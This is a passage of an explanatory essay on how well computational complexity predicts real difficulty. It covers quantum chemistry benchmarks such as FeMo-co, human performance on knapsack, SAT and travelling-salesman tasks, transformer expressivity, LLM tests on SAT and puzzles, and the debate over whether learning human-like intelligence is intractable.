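An alternative is to start with an easy Hamiltonian and change it slowly into the desired one. In a small model with two iron atoms, the time this took varied by eight orders of magnitude depending on the starting point, and good starting points were hard to identify in advance. A classical program can help find a better initial state, but a program that can do this efficiently may also be able to compute the energy.

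Lee and colleagues looked for exponential growth in the running time of classical methods and didn't find it. For chains of up to 120 carbon atoms, the running time of one standard method grew almost linearly while the error per atom stayed constant. A tensor network did about as well on a model magnet with up to 1,000 sites. They concluded that evidence for an exponential quantum advantage across chemistry "has yet to be found". They didn't rule out an exponential advantage for particular molecules or a useful polynomial one in general, and they didn't consider dynamics. Growth rates measured on chosen examples can't settle an asymptotic question, but the result shifts the burden of proof to those who expect exponential speed-ups.

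FeMo-co had long been the standard example of a molecule beyond classical methods. Zhai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Classical computational simulation of the FeMo-cofactor model to chemical accuracy*, studied the model that most estimates for quantum computers use, with 113 electrons in 76 orbitals. They found that its difficulty comes mainly from the number of candidates for the ground state, each of which is fairly simple:

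1. The magnetic directions of the metal atoms can combine in 35 ways, and the placement of the remaining electrons brings the total to 78,750 starting configurations.
2. A cheap method ranked these configurations, and increasingly accurate ones ranked the best candidates that remained.
3. The two most accurate methods, DMRG and coupled cluster theory, make different approximations. Zhai and colleagues extrapolated both to their exact limits, and the results agreed.

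Their cautious estimate of the energy has an uncertainty of 1.25 kcal/mol, close to the 1 kcal/mol that chemists call chemical accuracy. The estimate relies on the extrapolations, for which no theory exists. The lowest energy they computed with a strict guarantee is almost 9 kcal/mol higher than the estimate. They estimate that removing the extrapolation from the DMRG result would take 23 hours on all of the Frontier supercomputer under ideal conditions, while a recent estimate for a future quantum computer is 8.6 hours. The analysis also produced a much better starting state for quantum phase estimation, which has an overlap of about 0.45 with the states whose energies are within chemical accuracy of the lowest. This supports Lee and colleagues' argument that insight into a molecule tends to help both classical and quantum computation.

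Density functional theory works less well on this molecule. Its prediction of which arrangement of magnetic directions has the lowest energy depends heavily on the chosen functional, and most studies using the theory missed a family of arrangements that Zhai and colleagues found to be practically tied for lowest.

Garnet Chan's group at Caltech led both of these studies. *Quantum chemistry, classical heuristics, and quantum advantage* (Chan, 2024) also proposes a conjecture, for others to test, about how the computation that classical methods require grows. *The Price of Quantum Advantage in Computational Chemistry* (Koh, Gratsea and colleagues, 2026), an independent comparison from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, reports classical calculations on seven demanding systems and estimates what a future error-corrected quantum computer would need for each. If such a machine cost $7,000 an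 hour, the classical calculation would be cheaper for six of the seven. For the smallest ruthenium catalyst model, the quantum computation would take a day and cost $168,000. The classical one took about six days on a single processor core, which would cost less than $10 at five cents an hour.

FeMo-co was the exception. The quantum computation would take 1.4 days on a machine with roughly 6 to 16 million physical qubits. Whether it would need fewer resources than a classical computation depends on the classical method and how one extrapolates the resources that method needs. Four of the seven classical calculations, including the one for FeMo-co, stopped before they reached the required accuracy, so the total resources they would need are estimates.

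Koh and colleagues also found errors in published classical results. For two models of the enzyme cytochrome P450, the accepted DMRG energies were too high by about 20 and 14 kcal/mol. The calculations had met the usual convergence criteria but reached a higher-energy state. Chemists expected DMRG to be accurate for models of these sizes. A method without guarantees can thus fail unnoticed, and ground-state chemistry may appear easy partly because nobody has checked some of the answers.

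### Forecasts for each task

Complexity theory has been most useful for sampling problems. Researchers choose circuits much as cryptographers choose keys, avoiding structure that a classical program could exploit, so the instances they run resemble the ones in the hardness conjectures. The classical methods that overturned Google's 2019 claim still take exponentially longer as circuits grow, so moderately larger and more accurate chips put the task out of reach of classical computers again. The theory gives no way to predict how many years a particular circuit will take to simulate.

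For dynamics, BQP-completeness is a fair guide to how hard it is to simulate long evolutions of strongly interacting particles in two or three dimensions, but a bad one for short evolutions, particles in a line, and layouts with few short loops. Many practical questions are also easier than the general task. Lee and colleagues point out that chemists can often treat the motion of heavy atoms without quantum mechanics, and that strong exchange of energy with the surroundings may make other processes simpler to simulate.

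QMA-completeness is weak evidence that the ground states of molecules and materials are hard to simulate in practice. The instances in the proofs are artificial, physical systems tend not to reach such states, and classical methods have worked for most of the systems people have tried. Chemists can learn more by running several unrelated methods on the molecule they are studying and comparing the energies. Koh and colleagues discovered the errors in the P450 results this way.

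## How well complexity predicts difficulty for people and language models

Chemists, cryptographers and chip designers measure how hard an instance is by running programs on it. Psychologists and AI researchers have run similar tests on people and language models, choosing the instances themselves and counting mistakes.

### Packing a knapsack

In the knapsack problem, each item has a value and a weight, and the task is to find the most valuable set of items whose total weight stays within a limit. The problem is NP-hard. In *How Humans Solve Complex Problems*, Murawski and Bossaerts (2016) gave 20 people eight instances on a screen, with two attempts at each and four minutes per attempt. Participants earned more for submitting more valuable sets.

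Participants found the best set in 37.4% of attempts, but the success rate ranged from 3% on the hardest instance to 74% on the easiest. NP-hardness can't explain that range, because all eight instances were of the same problem. They were also tiny, with an average of 1,381 ways to fill the knapsack, which a computer can check in a fraction of a second.

Murawski and Bossaerts therefore looked for properties of individual instances, and the one they stress most is Sahni-k. A greedy rule packs items in descending order of value per unit of weight, skipping any that no longer fit. Sartaj Sahni's algorithm starts with each possible set of k items and uses the greedy rule to add the rest. An instance's Sahni-k is the smallest k for which the algorithm finds the best set.

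Suppose the limit is 10 kg, a camera worth 12 weighs 6 kg, and two books worth 9 each weigh 5 kg each. The greedy rule packs the camera first because it has the highest value per kilogram, which leaves no room for a book. If we pack one book first, the rule then adds the other, for a total value of 18. Sahni-k is 1 because the greedy rule finds the best packing only after we place one correct item.

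People succeeded less often as Sahni-k rose, and an earlier experiment with 124 participants on the same instances gave the same result. Success also fell as the number of items grew and as values and weights became more closely correlated, which makes the greedy ranking harder to work out. Eight instances are too few to separate these effects. Sahni-k also can't be used to forecast difficulty, because calculating it requires already knowing the best set.

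Participants didn't seem to know when they had found the best set. Of those who found it on their first attempt, 31% missed it on their second. As with the tour of the Korean bars, finding the best answer is different from proving that no other answer is better.

### Measures that work across tasks

In *Task-independent metrics of computational hardness predict human cognitive performance*, Franco, Doroc and colleagues (2022) looked for measures of hardness that apply to more than one problem. They gave 24 people 3-SAT formulas, displayed as light bulbs with switches, and gave 23 others travelling salesman maps. They compared the results with earlier data on the knapsack problem. Every question was yes-or-no, such as whether a tour within a given length exists.

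One of their measures, typical-case complexity, depends on how constrained an instance is. Random instances of all three problems tend to be hardest for programs near the threshold where half of them have a solution. For the five-variable 3-SAT formulas in the experiment, the threshold was at 4.8 clauses per variable. For the maps, the corresponding quantity is the permitted length relative to the area and the number of cities. Anyone can calculate this quantity without solving the instance.

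Their other main measure, instance complexity, is the gap between the target in the question and the best achievable value, scaled to the size of the instance. If the shortest tour is 100 km, it is easy to tell that 150 km is enough, but hard to tell whether 101 km or 99 km is. One has to solve the optimisation problem before calculating this gap.

| Task | Instance size | Time limit | Correct answers | Odds of a correct answer near the threshold | Variation in accuracy explained by the gap |
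|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travelling salesman | 20 cities | 40 s | 85% | about 8 times lower | 74% |
| 3-SAT | 5 variables | 110 s | 87% | about 5 times lower | 17% |
| Knapsack | 6 items | 25 s | 83% | about 4 times lower | 47% |

Dividing the odds of a correct answer by eight would lower an accuracy of 95% to about 70%. People also spent about 5 seconds longer on maps near the threshold and about 16 seconds longer on formulas near it.

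The best assignment for a satisfiable 3-SAT formula satisfies all the clauses, so the gap is zero for every such formula and explains little of the variation for 3-SAT. The number of solutions is more informative for these formulas. In all three tasks, people were more accurate when there were more solutions.

These results are good evidence that some of what makes an instance hard for programs also makes it hard for people. They don't show that a problem's complexity class predicts human difficulty, because all three problems are NP-complete (both in NP and NP-hard) and the researchers kept instance size fixed within each task. Testing whether the class predicts difficulty would require comparing them with problems in P. The instances were also random, so the measures may work less well for everyday schedules or shopping trips.

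For *The neural dynamics associated with computational complexity*, Franco, Bossaerts and Murawski (2024) scanned the brains of 20 people while each answered 56 knapsack questions. The participants were right 78% of the time, and their odds of a correct answer were about a third as high near the threshold. In the last quarter of the 22 seconds of solving time, harder instances came with more activity in several regions that respond to many kinds of demanding task, including the anterior insula and the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex.

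They had expected a difference from the start, because a person can estimate how constrained an instance is with one sum and one division. But they found no significant difference in the first quarter, and in the second quarter several regions were less active on the harder instances. So people probably don't recognise a hard instance at a glance. The later activity may just reflect continued effort, in which case it adds little to the accuracy figures.

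Standard decision theory assumes that people can rank all their options. In *Uncertainty and computational complexity*, Bossaerts, Yadav and Murawski (2018) argue that people can't, because doing so is usually intractable. They calculate that ranking all 1,024 possible bundles of ten goods could take 102 million pairwise comparisons, but merge sort needs at most 9,217. Their point still holds for a supermarket with thousands of products, but only because the number of bundles doubles with each added product. This argument doesn't depend on the knapsack experiments, which don't test it.

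### Quick tours that are nearly optimal

People do well when they only have to draw a short tour. James MacGregor and Thomas Ormerod reported in 1996 that people's tours of 10 or 20 points came close to the best tours known and were much better than those produced by three standard heuristics. In 2006 Matthew Dry, Michael Lee and two co-authors tested people on maps of up to 120 points and found that solution times grew roughly in proportion to the number of points.

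This is compatible with the mistakes that Franco and colleagues' participants made on 20-city maps, because they had a different question to answer: whether any tour was within a given length limit. Suppose the shortest tour is 100 km and someone quickly finds one of 103 km. If the limit is 110 km, that tour proves that the answer is yes. If the limit is 101 km, it doesn't, and the person has to find a better tour or work out that none exists. A nearly optimal tour is therefore enough for most limits, but not for those close to the optimum.

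The same contrast appears within the knapsack experiment. Participants usually missed the best set, but their sets were worth 97.4% of the maximum on average. Even filling the knapsack at random would give 85.3%. Across the eight instances, participants tended to come closer to the maximum value where they found the best set less often, with a correlation of 0.84.

Flat maps also suit human vision. MacGregor and Ormerod found that difficulty depended on the number of points inside the outer boundary, not on the total number. If all the points are on the boundary, the shortest tour follows it, as with the delivery firm whose customers live around a lake. People would probably do far worse with a table of arbitrary distances.

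### What a transformer can compute

Most language models are transformers, a type of neural network that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To choose each token, the network passes the text so far through a fixed number of layers. Each layer processes all the tokens in parallel, so a longer text gets more computation but no more layers.

William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in 2023 that a transformer whose numbers have limited precision can solve only problems in TC⁰ in a single pass. These are the problems that circuits with a fixed number of layers and polynomially many gates can solve, where a gate may test whether most of its inputs are true. *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?* (Hazra, Venturato and colleagues, 2025) reviews this and later results, including one about 2-SAT, the version of SAT with two variables per clause, which is in P.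 A single pass can't solve 2-SAT at every size unless L and NL, two classes defined by small amounts of memory, are equal. Most theorists think they aren't, but nobody has proved it.

Written intermediate steps remove much of this limit. Zhiyuan Li and colleagues proved in 2024 that a transformer that writes T steps can compute anything a circuit with T gates can. It can write down the value of one gate at a time and read earlier values back from its own text, so each pass only has to compute one gate. Polynomially many steps are therefore enough for every problem in P. They probably aren't enough for 3-SAT in the worst case, but no other method is known to solve every 3-SAT instance in polynomial time either.

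Both results are about what is possible in principle. The limit on a single pass applies as inputs grow without bound, so a network with many layers may still handle every instance of practical size. Li and colleagues proved that suitable networks exist, not that training will find them. A model that can also run programs only has to write a correct program and run it.

### Sikka and Sikka's argument

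In *Hallucination Stations*, Sikka and Sikka (2025) argue that the number of operations a language model performs in one pass firmly limits the tasks it can do. For a prompt of N tokens, each represented by d numbers, they estimate that a pass takes roughly N²·d operations, whatever the task. A small Llama model, for example, used about 109 billion operations on any 17-token prompt. They reason that a model can't correctly carry out a task that needs more operations than the model performs. They conclude that models, and agents built on them, will "unavoidably hallucinate" on tasks of complexity O(n³) or higher, where n is smaller than N, and can't reliably check each other's answers to such tasks.

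The main problem is that N²·d is the amount of computation in a single pass, and a model that writes a thousand tokens makes a thousand passes. Sikka and Sikka's first example is listing every string of a given length, but a model that writes a longer list also does more computation. They expect reasoning models, which write many intermediate steps before they answer, to have the same limit, because the basic operation is unchanged and the token budget is too small for many tasks. The budget does limit these models, but Li and colleagues prove that repeating the same basic operation lets a model solve harder problems.

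Sikka and Sikka also confuse upper and lower bounds in their examples. They treat multiplying two n-by-n matrices as a task that takes n³ operations. The school method takes that many, but the number of operations in Strassen's algorithm grows more slowly. Even n³ is within their limit of N²·d, because a prompt that spells out both matrices has at least 2n² tokens, which makes the limit at least 4n⁴·d. Their proof relies on Hartmanis and Stearns's theorem that machines can solve more problems when given more time. The theorem implies that some problems exceed any given limit, but it doesn't show that matrix multiplication or any of their other examples is one of them.

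They argue that checking can be harder than solving, using the example of a claim that some tour of 20 cities is the shortest. They calculate that verifying it means comparing about 10¹⁷ routes, but this assumes that the checker uses no bounds or heuristics. Bellman's algorithm needs only about 420 million steps for 20 cities, and the Waterloo team verified a shortest tour of 81,998 bars. For many other tasks, including every problem in NP when the answer is yes, checking a solution is easy.

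Despite these objections, a model that has to answer immediately can do only a fixed amount of computation on a given prompt, and if the task needs more, the model can only recall or guess the answer. The TC⁰ result is stricter because it also limits the number of consecutive steps. Neither limit applies to agents that write intermediate results and run programs. Sikka and Sikka themselves accept that several models working together can do more than one model alone.

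### Satisfiability tests

Hazra and colleagues tested language models on random 3-SAT formulas with up to ten variables. In one version, the model had to choose dishes for a group, so that each guest got at least one dish they liked or avoided at least one they disliked. GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek V3 did well on formulas far from the threshold, but their accuracy fell to about 10% near it. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, was more accurate near the threshold than the others were far from it. It often worked through the possibilities and backtracked, much as a simple SAT solver does.

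The pattern was different for larger formulas. In *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs*, Zhang, Chen and Chen (2026) gave models formulas with 75 variables, and most of the models answered "satisfiable" almost every time. Those models were therefore nearly always right at 3.5 clauses per variable and nearly always wrong at 5 or more, where the formulas become easier again for conventional solvers. *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (2026) reports the same bias, with Llama-3.3-70B calling 88% of the unsatisfiable formulas satisfiable.

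To correct for this, Zhang and colleagues made pairs of almost identical formulas, one satisfiable and one not, and gave credit only if a model classified both correctly. A model that always answers "satisfiable" then scores 0%, and one that guesses at random scores about 25%. GPT-5 scored 79% with 25 variables and 35% with 50, though only about a fifth of its 50-variable runs finished in time. On 2-SAT it still did well with 50 variables.

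This comparison comes closer to testing the effect of complexity class than any of the experiments on people, because the same model got questions in the same format from a problem in P and an NP-complete one. The model did better on the problem in P, as the classes would suggest. But random 2-SAT formulas become mostly unsatisfiable at about one clause per variable, so the 2-SAT formulas were probably also much shorter than the 3-SAT ones. NP-completeness also can't be the whole reason for the failures, since a conventional solver handles random 3-SAT formulas with 50 variables almost instantly.

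These scores are for models from 2025 and earlier. GPT-5, the strongest model that Zhang and colleagues tested, came out in August 2025, and developers have since released much more capable ones. Nobody appears to have published a comparable SAT test of the leading 2026 models.

### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, 2025) tested reasoning models on four puzzles that could be made gradually larger. In the Tower of Hanoi, for example, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Beyond a certain size, the accuracy of every reasoning model fell to zero. Near that point the models also began to write fewer reasoning tokens, although they were well below their limits, which were 64,000 tokens per attempt for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek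 R1. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed general problem-solving abilities for planning.

In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by the AI model Claude Opus, Lawsen (2025) objects that the test measured the length of the answer. A Tower of Hanoi with n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. At about ten tokens per move, the full list no longer fits in 64,000 tokens at around 13 disks. But Lawsen concedes that most models failed before nine disks, well below that limit. He suggests that they chose to stop early, and cites an output in which a model said it would stop to keep the answer from getting too long. This can't explain all the failures, because models beyond about eight disks also broke the rules and repeated earlier positions, according to *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025).

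Length can make accuracy collapse even without a token limit. Suppose a model gets each token right with probability 0.9995 and never corrects a mistake. Its chance of a perfect answer is 73% for six disks, 53% for seven, 28% for eight, 8% for nine and 0.6% for ten. The chance falls even though the model is equally reliable at every step, because each extra disk doubles the number of steps. This is only an illustration, since real models can sometimes notice and correct their mistakes. It also doesn't explain why the models wrote fewer reasoning tokens on larger puzzles.

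Lawsen's objection to another puzzle, River Crossing, is decisive. In this puzzle, pairs of people have to cross a river in a small boat, with restrictions on who may be together. With six or more pairs and a boat that holds three people, the puzzle has no solution, yet the models scored zero for failing to solve it.

The number of moves is also a poor measure of how hard a puzzle is. Writing out the Tower of Hanoi solution takes exponential time because the solution is exponentially long, but choosing each move is easy. Sikka and Sikka cite the puzzle as a task that requires exponential computation, which is true only because of the solution's length. In Blocks World, another of the four puzzles, the player rearranges stacks of blocks. A solution close to the shortest is easy to compute, but finding the shortest is NP-hard. The prompt asked for the shortest solution, although the scoring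 accepted any valid one.

In a small preliminary test, Lawsen also asked several models to write a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, instead of listing the 32,767 moves. They nearly always succeeded in under 5,000 tokens. This shows that they could describe the method, but they may have remembered the program, since it is a standard textbook exercise.

*FrontierOR* (2026) is a harder test of whether models can write useful algorithms. It uses optimisation problems from research journals, with up to 100 million variables, and measures how efficient the models' algorithms are. Current models still struggle to turn a program that runs into a fast one, although repeated automated improvement helped considerably on the hardest tasks. The problems are also demanding for existing methods, as 48% of the reference algorithms' runs on the large instances took more than the permitted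 hour.

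## The claim that learning human-like intelligence is intractable

Zhiyuan Li and colleagues proved that suitable transformers exist for every problem in P, but someone still has to find their weights, the numbers that determine what a network computes. In 1988 Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved that finding weights is NP-complete for a network of only three nodes. Some cognitive scientists have since argued that building a human-like mind by machine learning is infeasible for a similar reason.

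### Training a three-node network

Each node in Blum and Rivest's network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results, and outputs 1 if the total reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise. Two nodes read the n inputs, and the third outputs 1 only if both of the others do. The training problem is to decide whether any weights and thresholds give the right output for every example on a list.

The proof is a reduction from set splitting, the NP-complete problem of dividing n people between two rooms so that no group on a given list ends up entirely in one room.

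1. The network gets one input per person.
2. The output should be 1 for the all-zeros example. It should also be 1 for each group's example, which has 1s for the group's members and 0s for everyone else.
3. The output should be 0 for each example with a single 1. At least one of the first two nodes must then output 0 for that person, who goes into the room with that node's number.
4. Suppose a whole group were in room 1. The first node outputs 1 for the all-zeros example, so its threshold is zero or less. Each member's weight is below that threshold, so the weights are negative and their sum is below it too. The first node would then output 0 for the group's example, which is wrong.

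Weights that fit all the examples therefore give a valid division. Conversely, a valid division gives weights that fit them. The first node can use a weight of −1 for each person in room 1, a weight of n for everyone else and a threshold of −1/2, and the second node can do the same for room 2.

Blum and Rivest also found that a more powerful network can be easier to train. If the third node instead outputs whether the first two agree, training is still NP-complete. But a single node can classify the inputs in the same way if it also receives the product of every pair of inputs. With 100 yes-or-no inputs, this node has 5,050 weights, and linear programming finds them in polynomial time.

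Theorists distinguish proper from improper learning. In both, the learner sees random examples of an unknown function and must find a rule that is right about nearly all new examples. Proper learning requires a rule of the same form as the function, such as a three-node network. Improper learning allows any rule that a program can apply quickly. Hirahara (2022), in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP*, reviews proofs that proper learning is NP-hard for several simple forms. Nobody has proved that improper learning is NP-hard, and Benny Applebaum, Boaz Barak and David Xiao showed in 2008 that the usual kinds of reduction can't prove it unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses.

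### Learning an encrypted bit

The missing evidence comes from cryptography. Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant showed in 1989 that if RSA is secure, some functions are hard to learn however the learner represents them. In a toy version of RSA, a sender encrypts a number by cubing it and keeping the remainder after division by 33, so 4 becomes 31. The function to learn takes the encrypted number and outputs whether the original was even or odd. The owner of the private key can compute this easily by raising 31 to the 7th power and again keeping the remainder after division by 33, which is 4, an even number.

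At real key sizes, examples of this function don't help a learner. Anyone can produce them without the private key, by choosing a number, noting whether it is even and encrypting it. Other cryptographers had shown that a small but reliable advantage over chance in guessing whether an encrypted number is even is enough to recover the whole number. A method that learned to guess this well from examples would therefore be an attack on RSA. Kearns and Valiant concluded that no efficient method can learn every function that a small threshold network with a fixed number of layers can compute.

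### Why training usually works

Engineers get around Blum and Rivest's result by using far more nodes than the task needs. If a network has as many middle nodes as there are examples, one can usually give those nodes random weights and find the output weights by solving a system of linear equations, one per example. In practice, engineers use gradient descent, which repeatedly changes all the weights slightly in the direction that most reduces the error. In 2016 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues gave photographs random labels, and standard networks still learned to reproduce all the labels, though they could do no better than chance on new photographs.

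Learning methods can usually fit their training examples without much trouble. Predicting correctly on new inputs is harder and depends on whether the method's inductive bias, its tendency to prefer some patterns to others, suits the data. For example, a convolutional network applies the same small filters everywhere in an image, so what it learns about an edge in one corner carries over to the others. This suits photographs, in which similar shapes appear in different places.

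The theory still predicts failure where there are no partial patterns to find. Suppose each example is a string of 50 bits, and its label depends on whether a secret subset of the bits contains an odd number of 1s. A learner that has found all but one of the right bits does no better than chance. Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Ohad Shamir and Shaked Shammah showed in 2017 that the gradient is almost the same for nearly all of the 2⁵⁰ possible subsets, so it reveals almost nothing about which subset is correct. Gaussian elimination can find the subset from little more than 50 examples. But if a fixed share of the labels are wrong, nobody knows a polynomial-time method.

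Extra information can remove the difficulty. In 2022 Noam Wies, Yoav Levine and Amnon Shashua proved that networks can learn such functions efficiently when the training examples also include the intermediate results.

### The AI-by-Learning problem

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) draw a much broader conclusion from hardness results for learning. They claim that producing a human-like machine by learning from human behaviour would take an astronomical amount of time and data. They don't consider such a machine impossible in principle, because they accept that human thought is a form of computation.

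They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can draw samples from a distribution D of situations and what people do in them. A situation s is a string of n bits, and a behaviour is a string of m bits. Of the set B of all possible behaviours, only those in a smaller set B_s are ones that a person might show in situation s. Given D and a size limit K, the engineer has to find a program of at most K bits for an algorithm A such that

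Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n).

The fraction |B_s|/|B| is the success rate of random guessing. The engineer's method only has to produce such a program with probability δ(n), and both δ and ε can be as small as 1/nᵈ for some fixed d. If 10 out of 1,000 behaviours are appropriate, guessing succeeds 1% of the time, so with n = 100 and ε = 1/n², a program that succeeds 1.01% of the time would be good enough.

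The engineer has other advantages that real engineers lack. The data contain no errors or sampling bias, a suitable algorithm is guaranteed to exist, and any learning method is allowed, including ones nobody has invented yet. The candidate algorithms may all run in polynomial time, so the difficulty can't come from running them. Van Rooij and colleagues reason that if the task is intractable even under these conditions, the real task must be at least as hard.

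### The proof

The proof uses a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. Its input is a number k and a way of sampling strings of n bits, each with a one-bit label. Either some efficient program of at most k bits always predicts the label correctly, or no program of that size does more than negligibly better than a coin toss. The task is to decide which is true. Hirahara proved that the problem is NP-hard, using reductions that make random choices.

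Van Rooij and colleagues show how an efficient method for AI-by-Learning would solve Perfect-vs-Chance:

1. Treat each string as a situation and its label as the behaviour, and set K to k.
2. Run the learning method and test the resulting program on fresh samples.
3. Repeat this a polynomial number of times and keep the most accurate program.
4. If it does noticeably better than a coin toss, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise, answer that no program beats chance.

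If a perfect program exists, the method succeeds often enough for one of the repetitions to produce a good program. If none exists, no program of the permitted size can pass the test except by a fluke. AI-by-Learning is therefore intractable if, as nearly all theorists believe, fast randomised algorithms can't solve NP-hard problems. Van Rooij and colleagues call this the Ingenia Theorem.

They infer that any AI system built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy", which seems human-like only until someone tests it rigorously. The claim covers substantial abilities such as language and reasoning as well as whole minds. They argue that building a mind piece by piece wouldn't help, because if making the pieces and joining them were both tractable, the whole task would be too.

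They also say that current systems fail even the theorem's low standard and are "wrong in exponentially many situations". The second claim is weaker than it sounds, because a system that was right in 99.9% of the roughly 10³⁰ situations of 100 bits would still be wrong in about 10²⁷ of them. The first is hard to reconcile with ordinary experience, because language models give sensible replies to questions most of the time, while a random string of words is almost never a sensible reply. No single measurement can strictly refute the first claim, because the standard concerns what happens as n grows. For the same reason, the theorem can't establish that a particular system fails the standard.

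### Guerzhoy's reply

The main objection, made by Guerzhoy (2024) in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, is that the argument gives the distribution D two meanings. In the informal account D describes human behaviour, but the proof needs a method that works for any distribution a program can sample in polynomial time. A method could learn human behaviour and still fail on the distributions in Perfect-vs-Chance, in which case the reduction wouldn't work. If D can be any such distribution, the theorem means only that some efficiently computable functions are unlearnable, which theorists have known since the 1980s. *Computational Brain & Behavior*, which had published the original argument, published the reply in 2026.

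Guerzhoy uses ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, to illustrate the problem. Nothing in the proof is specific to people, so one could replace "human behaviour" with "ImageNet labels" and conclude that learning to classify these photographs is intractable. But in 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained a convolutional network to classify them well. ImageNet is a fixed collection, while the theorem is about growing inputs, but Guerzhoy's other example is easy for images of every size. The task is to learn whether an image's average brightness is above or below a certain level.

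Human behaviour is far from arbitrary. People's chess moves obey the rules of chess, and the scenes they respond to have the regularities of natural images. The restriction to distributions that a program can sample efficiently doesn't capture this structure, since it also allows behaviour generated by a cryptographic hash function, whose input nobody can feasibly recover from its output. Guerzhoy compares the argument to calling one particular SAT formula intractable because SAT is NP-complete, when the formula might have only two variables per clause and so be easy to solve. Hardness in the worst case doesn't show that the instances met in practice are hard. The theorem also doesn't give a lower bound on the real task, because van Rooij and colleagues made the engineer's problem easier in some ways but possibly much harder by allowing behaviour that lacks this structure.

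A repair would have to overcome several obstacles:

- **A definition of human-like behaviour.** Nobody can reduce a mathematical problem to learning human behaviour without a mathematical description of that behaviour. One could instead try to prove that human behaviour is almost arbitrary in some relevant sense, which Guerzhoy would find very interesting.
- **Hard parts of human behaviour.** People can follow algorithms, and some algorithms have unlearnable outputs. But people usually need pen and paper for these, and the written steps may make learning easier. Leaving the steps out can make the task unnatural. No one could learn to predict messages encrypted with a secret random key that never appears in the data, but this says little about human intelligence. The repair would need a part of human behaviour that is both unlearnable and worth learning.
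- **Inductive bias.** No learning method is best for all possible data, but some suit a particular kind. The proof would have to rule out a method whose bias happens to suit human behaviour.

Guerzhoy doesn't claim that machine learning will produce human-level AI, and he agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved it inevitable. Their argument counts against anyone who claims that success is guaranteed. But most forecasts of human-level AI rest on observed progress, and one can expect a search to succeed without having a proof that it must.

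Van Rooij and her co-authors don't appear to have published a direct answer. She and Guest repeat the claim in *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence* (2026), where they expect the sun to die out before anyone creates human-level AI. They treat the theorem as established and don't discuss Guerzhoy's objection. Some of their other arguments don't depend on the theorem, and at least one of these seems right. They point out that tide tables predict the tides accurately without explaining them, so a system that predicts human behaviour isn't automatically a theory of how people think.

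### The limit on program size

Another weakness of the proof comes from how Hirahara constructs his hard distributions. He divides a secret bit into shares, so that only certain combinations of shares reveal it, and masks each share with its own long random string. A program that contains the right strings can unmask enough shares to recover the bit. It is NP-hard to tell how few strings are enough, and therefore whether a short program exists.

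A longer program that deals with all the shares always works and is easy to find. Hirahara notes that Gaussian elimination quickly produces a rule that fits the data, but that it is hard to decide whether the rule can be compressed. The rule only needs to record which input bits to add up, so it takes about n bits. The hard cases therefore arise only when the engineer's entire program has to be shorter than the description of a single situation.

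Real engineers, by contrast, work with models much larger than their inputs. A model with 100 billion 16-bit weights takes up 80,000 times as many bits as a prompt of a million tokens, at 20 bits per token. Van Rooij and colleagues allow the engineer to add memory, which only sets a larger K, but on Hirahara's distributions a modest amount of extra memory would be enough to solve the problem.

Without a tight size limit, P ≠ NP may not be enough to make learning hard. Hirahara and Nanashima proved that if NP is easy on average, efficient methods can learn from any distribution that a program can sample. The Ingenia Theorem could therefore be true in Heuristica, the world where NP problems are hard only in rare cases, even if machines there learned human behaviour easily. Cryptographic assumptions rule out Heuristica and make some distributions unlearnable for programs of any practical size.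 Van Rooij and colleagues could base their argument on these assumptions instead, but they would still have to show that human behaviour resembles encrypted data.

### The existence of human minds

A common reply to this claim is that human minds exist, so general intelligence can't be intractable. Van Rooij accepts part of this reply. In 2008 she defended the tractable cognition thesis, that people can have only cognitive abilities that a brain can carry out with realistic amounts of time and other resources. If the thesis is right, any theory on which people solve an intractable problem must be wrong as it stands.

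One version of the thesis equates "tractable" with "polynomial time". Van Rooij considers this too strict and prefers a condition from parameterised complexity, which allows running time to grow exponentially in a parameter that stays small in the situations people face. If a theory of some ability is intractable, a researcher can look for a parameter that makes it tractable when kept small, as with Bayesian inference, and test whether that parameter is small for people. This is a sound use of complexity results, because the theory specifies which inputs it covers.

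The thesis is compatible with the Ingenia Theorem, which concerns finding a program rather than running it. A program can be easy to run even when it is infeasible to find. In the RSA example, someone with the private key can decrypt a message in a fraction of a second, but nobody can feasibly learn to do so from examples. Brains run on about 20 watts, which is good evidence that running a human-like program is feasible. It doesn't follow that an engineer could find the program by observing what people do.

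Evolution did produce human-like intelligence, but with enormous resources. Nick Bostrom estimated in 2014 that simulating a billion years of nervous-system evolution in one year would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second. Even the lower figure would require about ten trillion computers like Frontier. Intelligence may also have evolved by luck. As Bostrom and Carl Shulman pointed out in 2012, anyone who asks how likely intelligence was to evolve lives on a planet where it did, so its appearance here is only weak evidence that it was likely. But engineers, unlike evolution, can aim for intelligence and copy existing examples of it, so they may need far less computation.

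Children are a better counterexample. A child hears at most about 100 million words by age 13 and learns to speak and act like the people nearby. If no efficient method could learn human behaviour from examples, children couldn't either. Van Rooij and colleagues could answer that a child starts with a brain that evolution has already shaped. But the theorem is supposed to cover every method, including one that starts with the same advantages. Engineers don't know how to reproduce that starting point. Finding it, or another that works as well, might be extremely hard, but the theorem provides no estimate of the difficulty.

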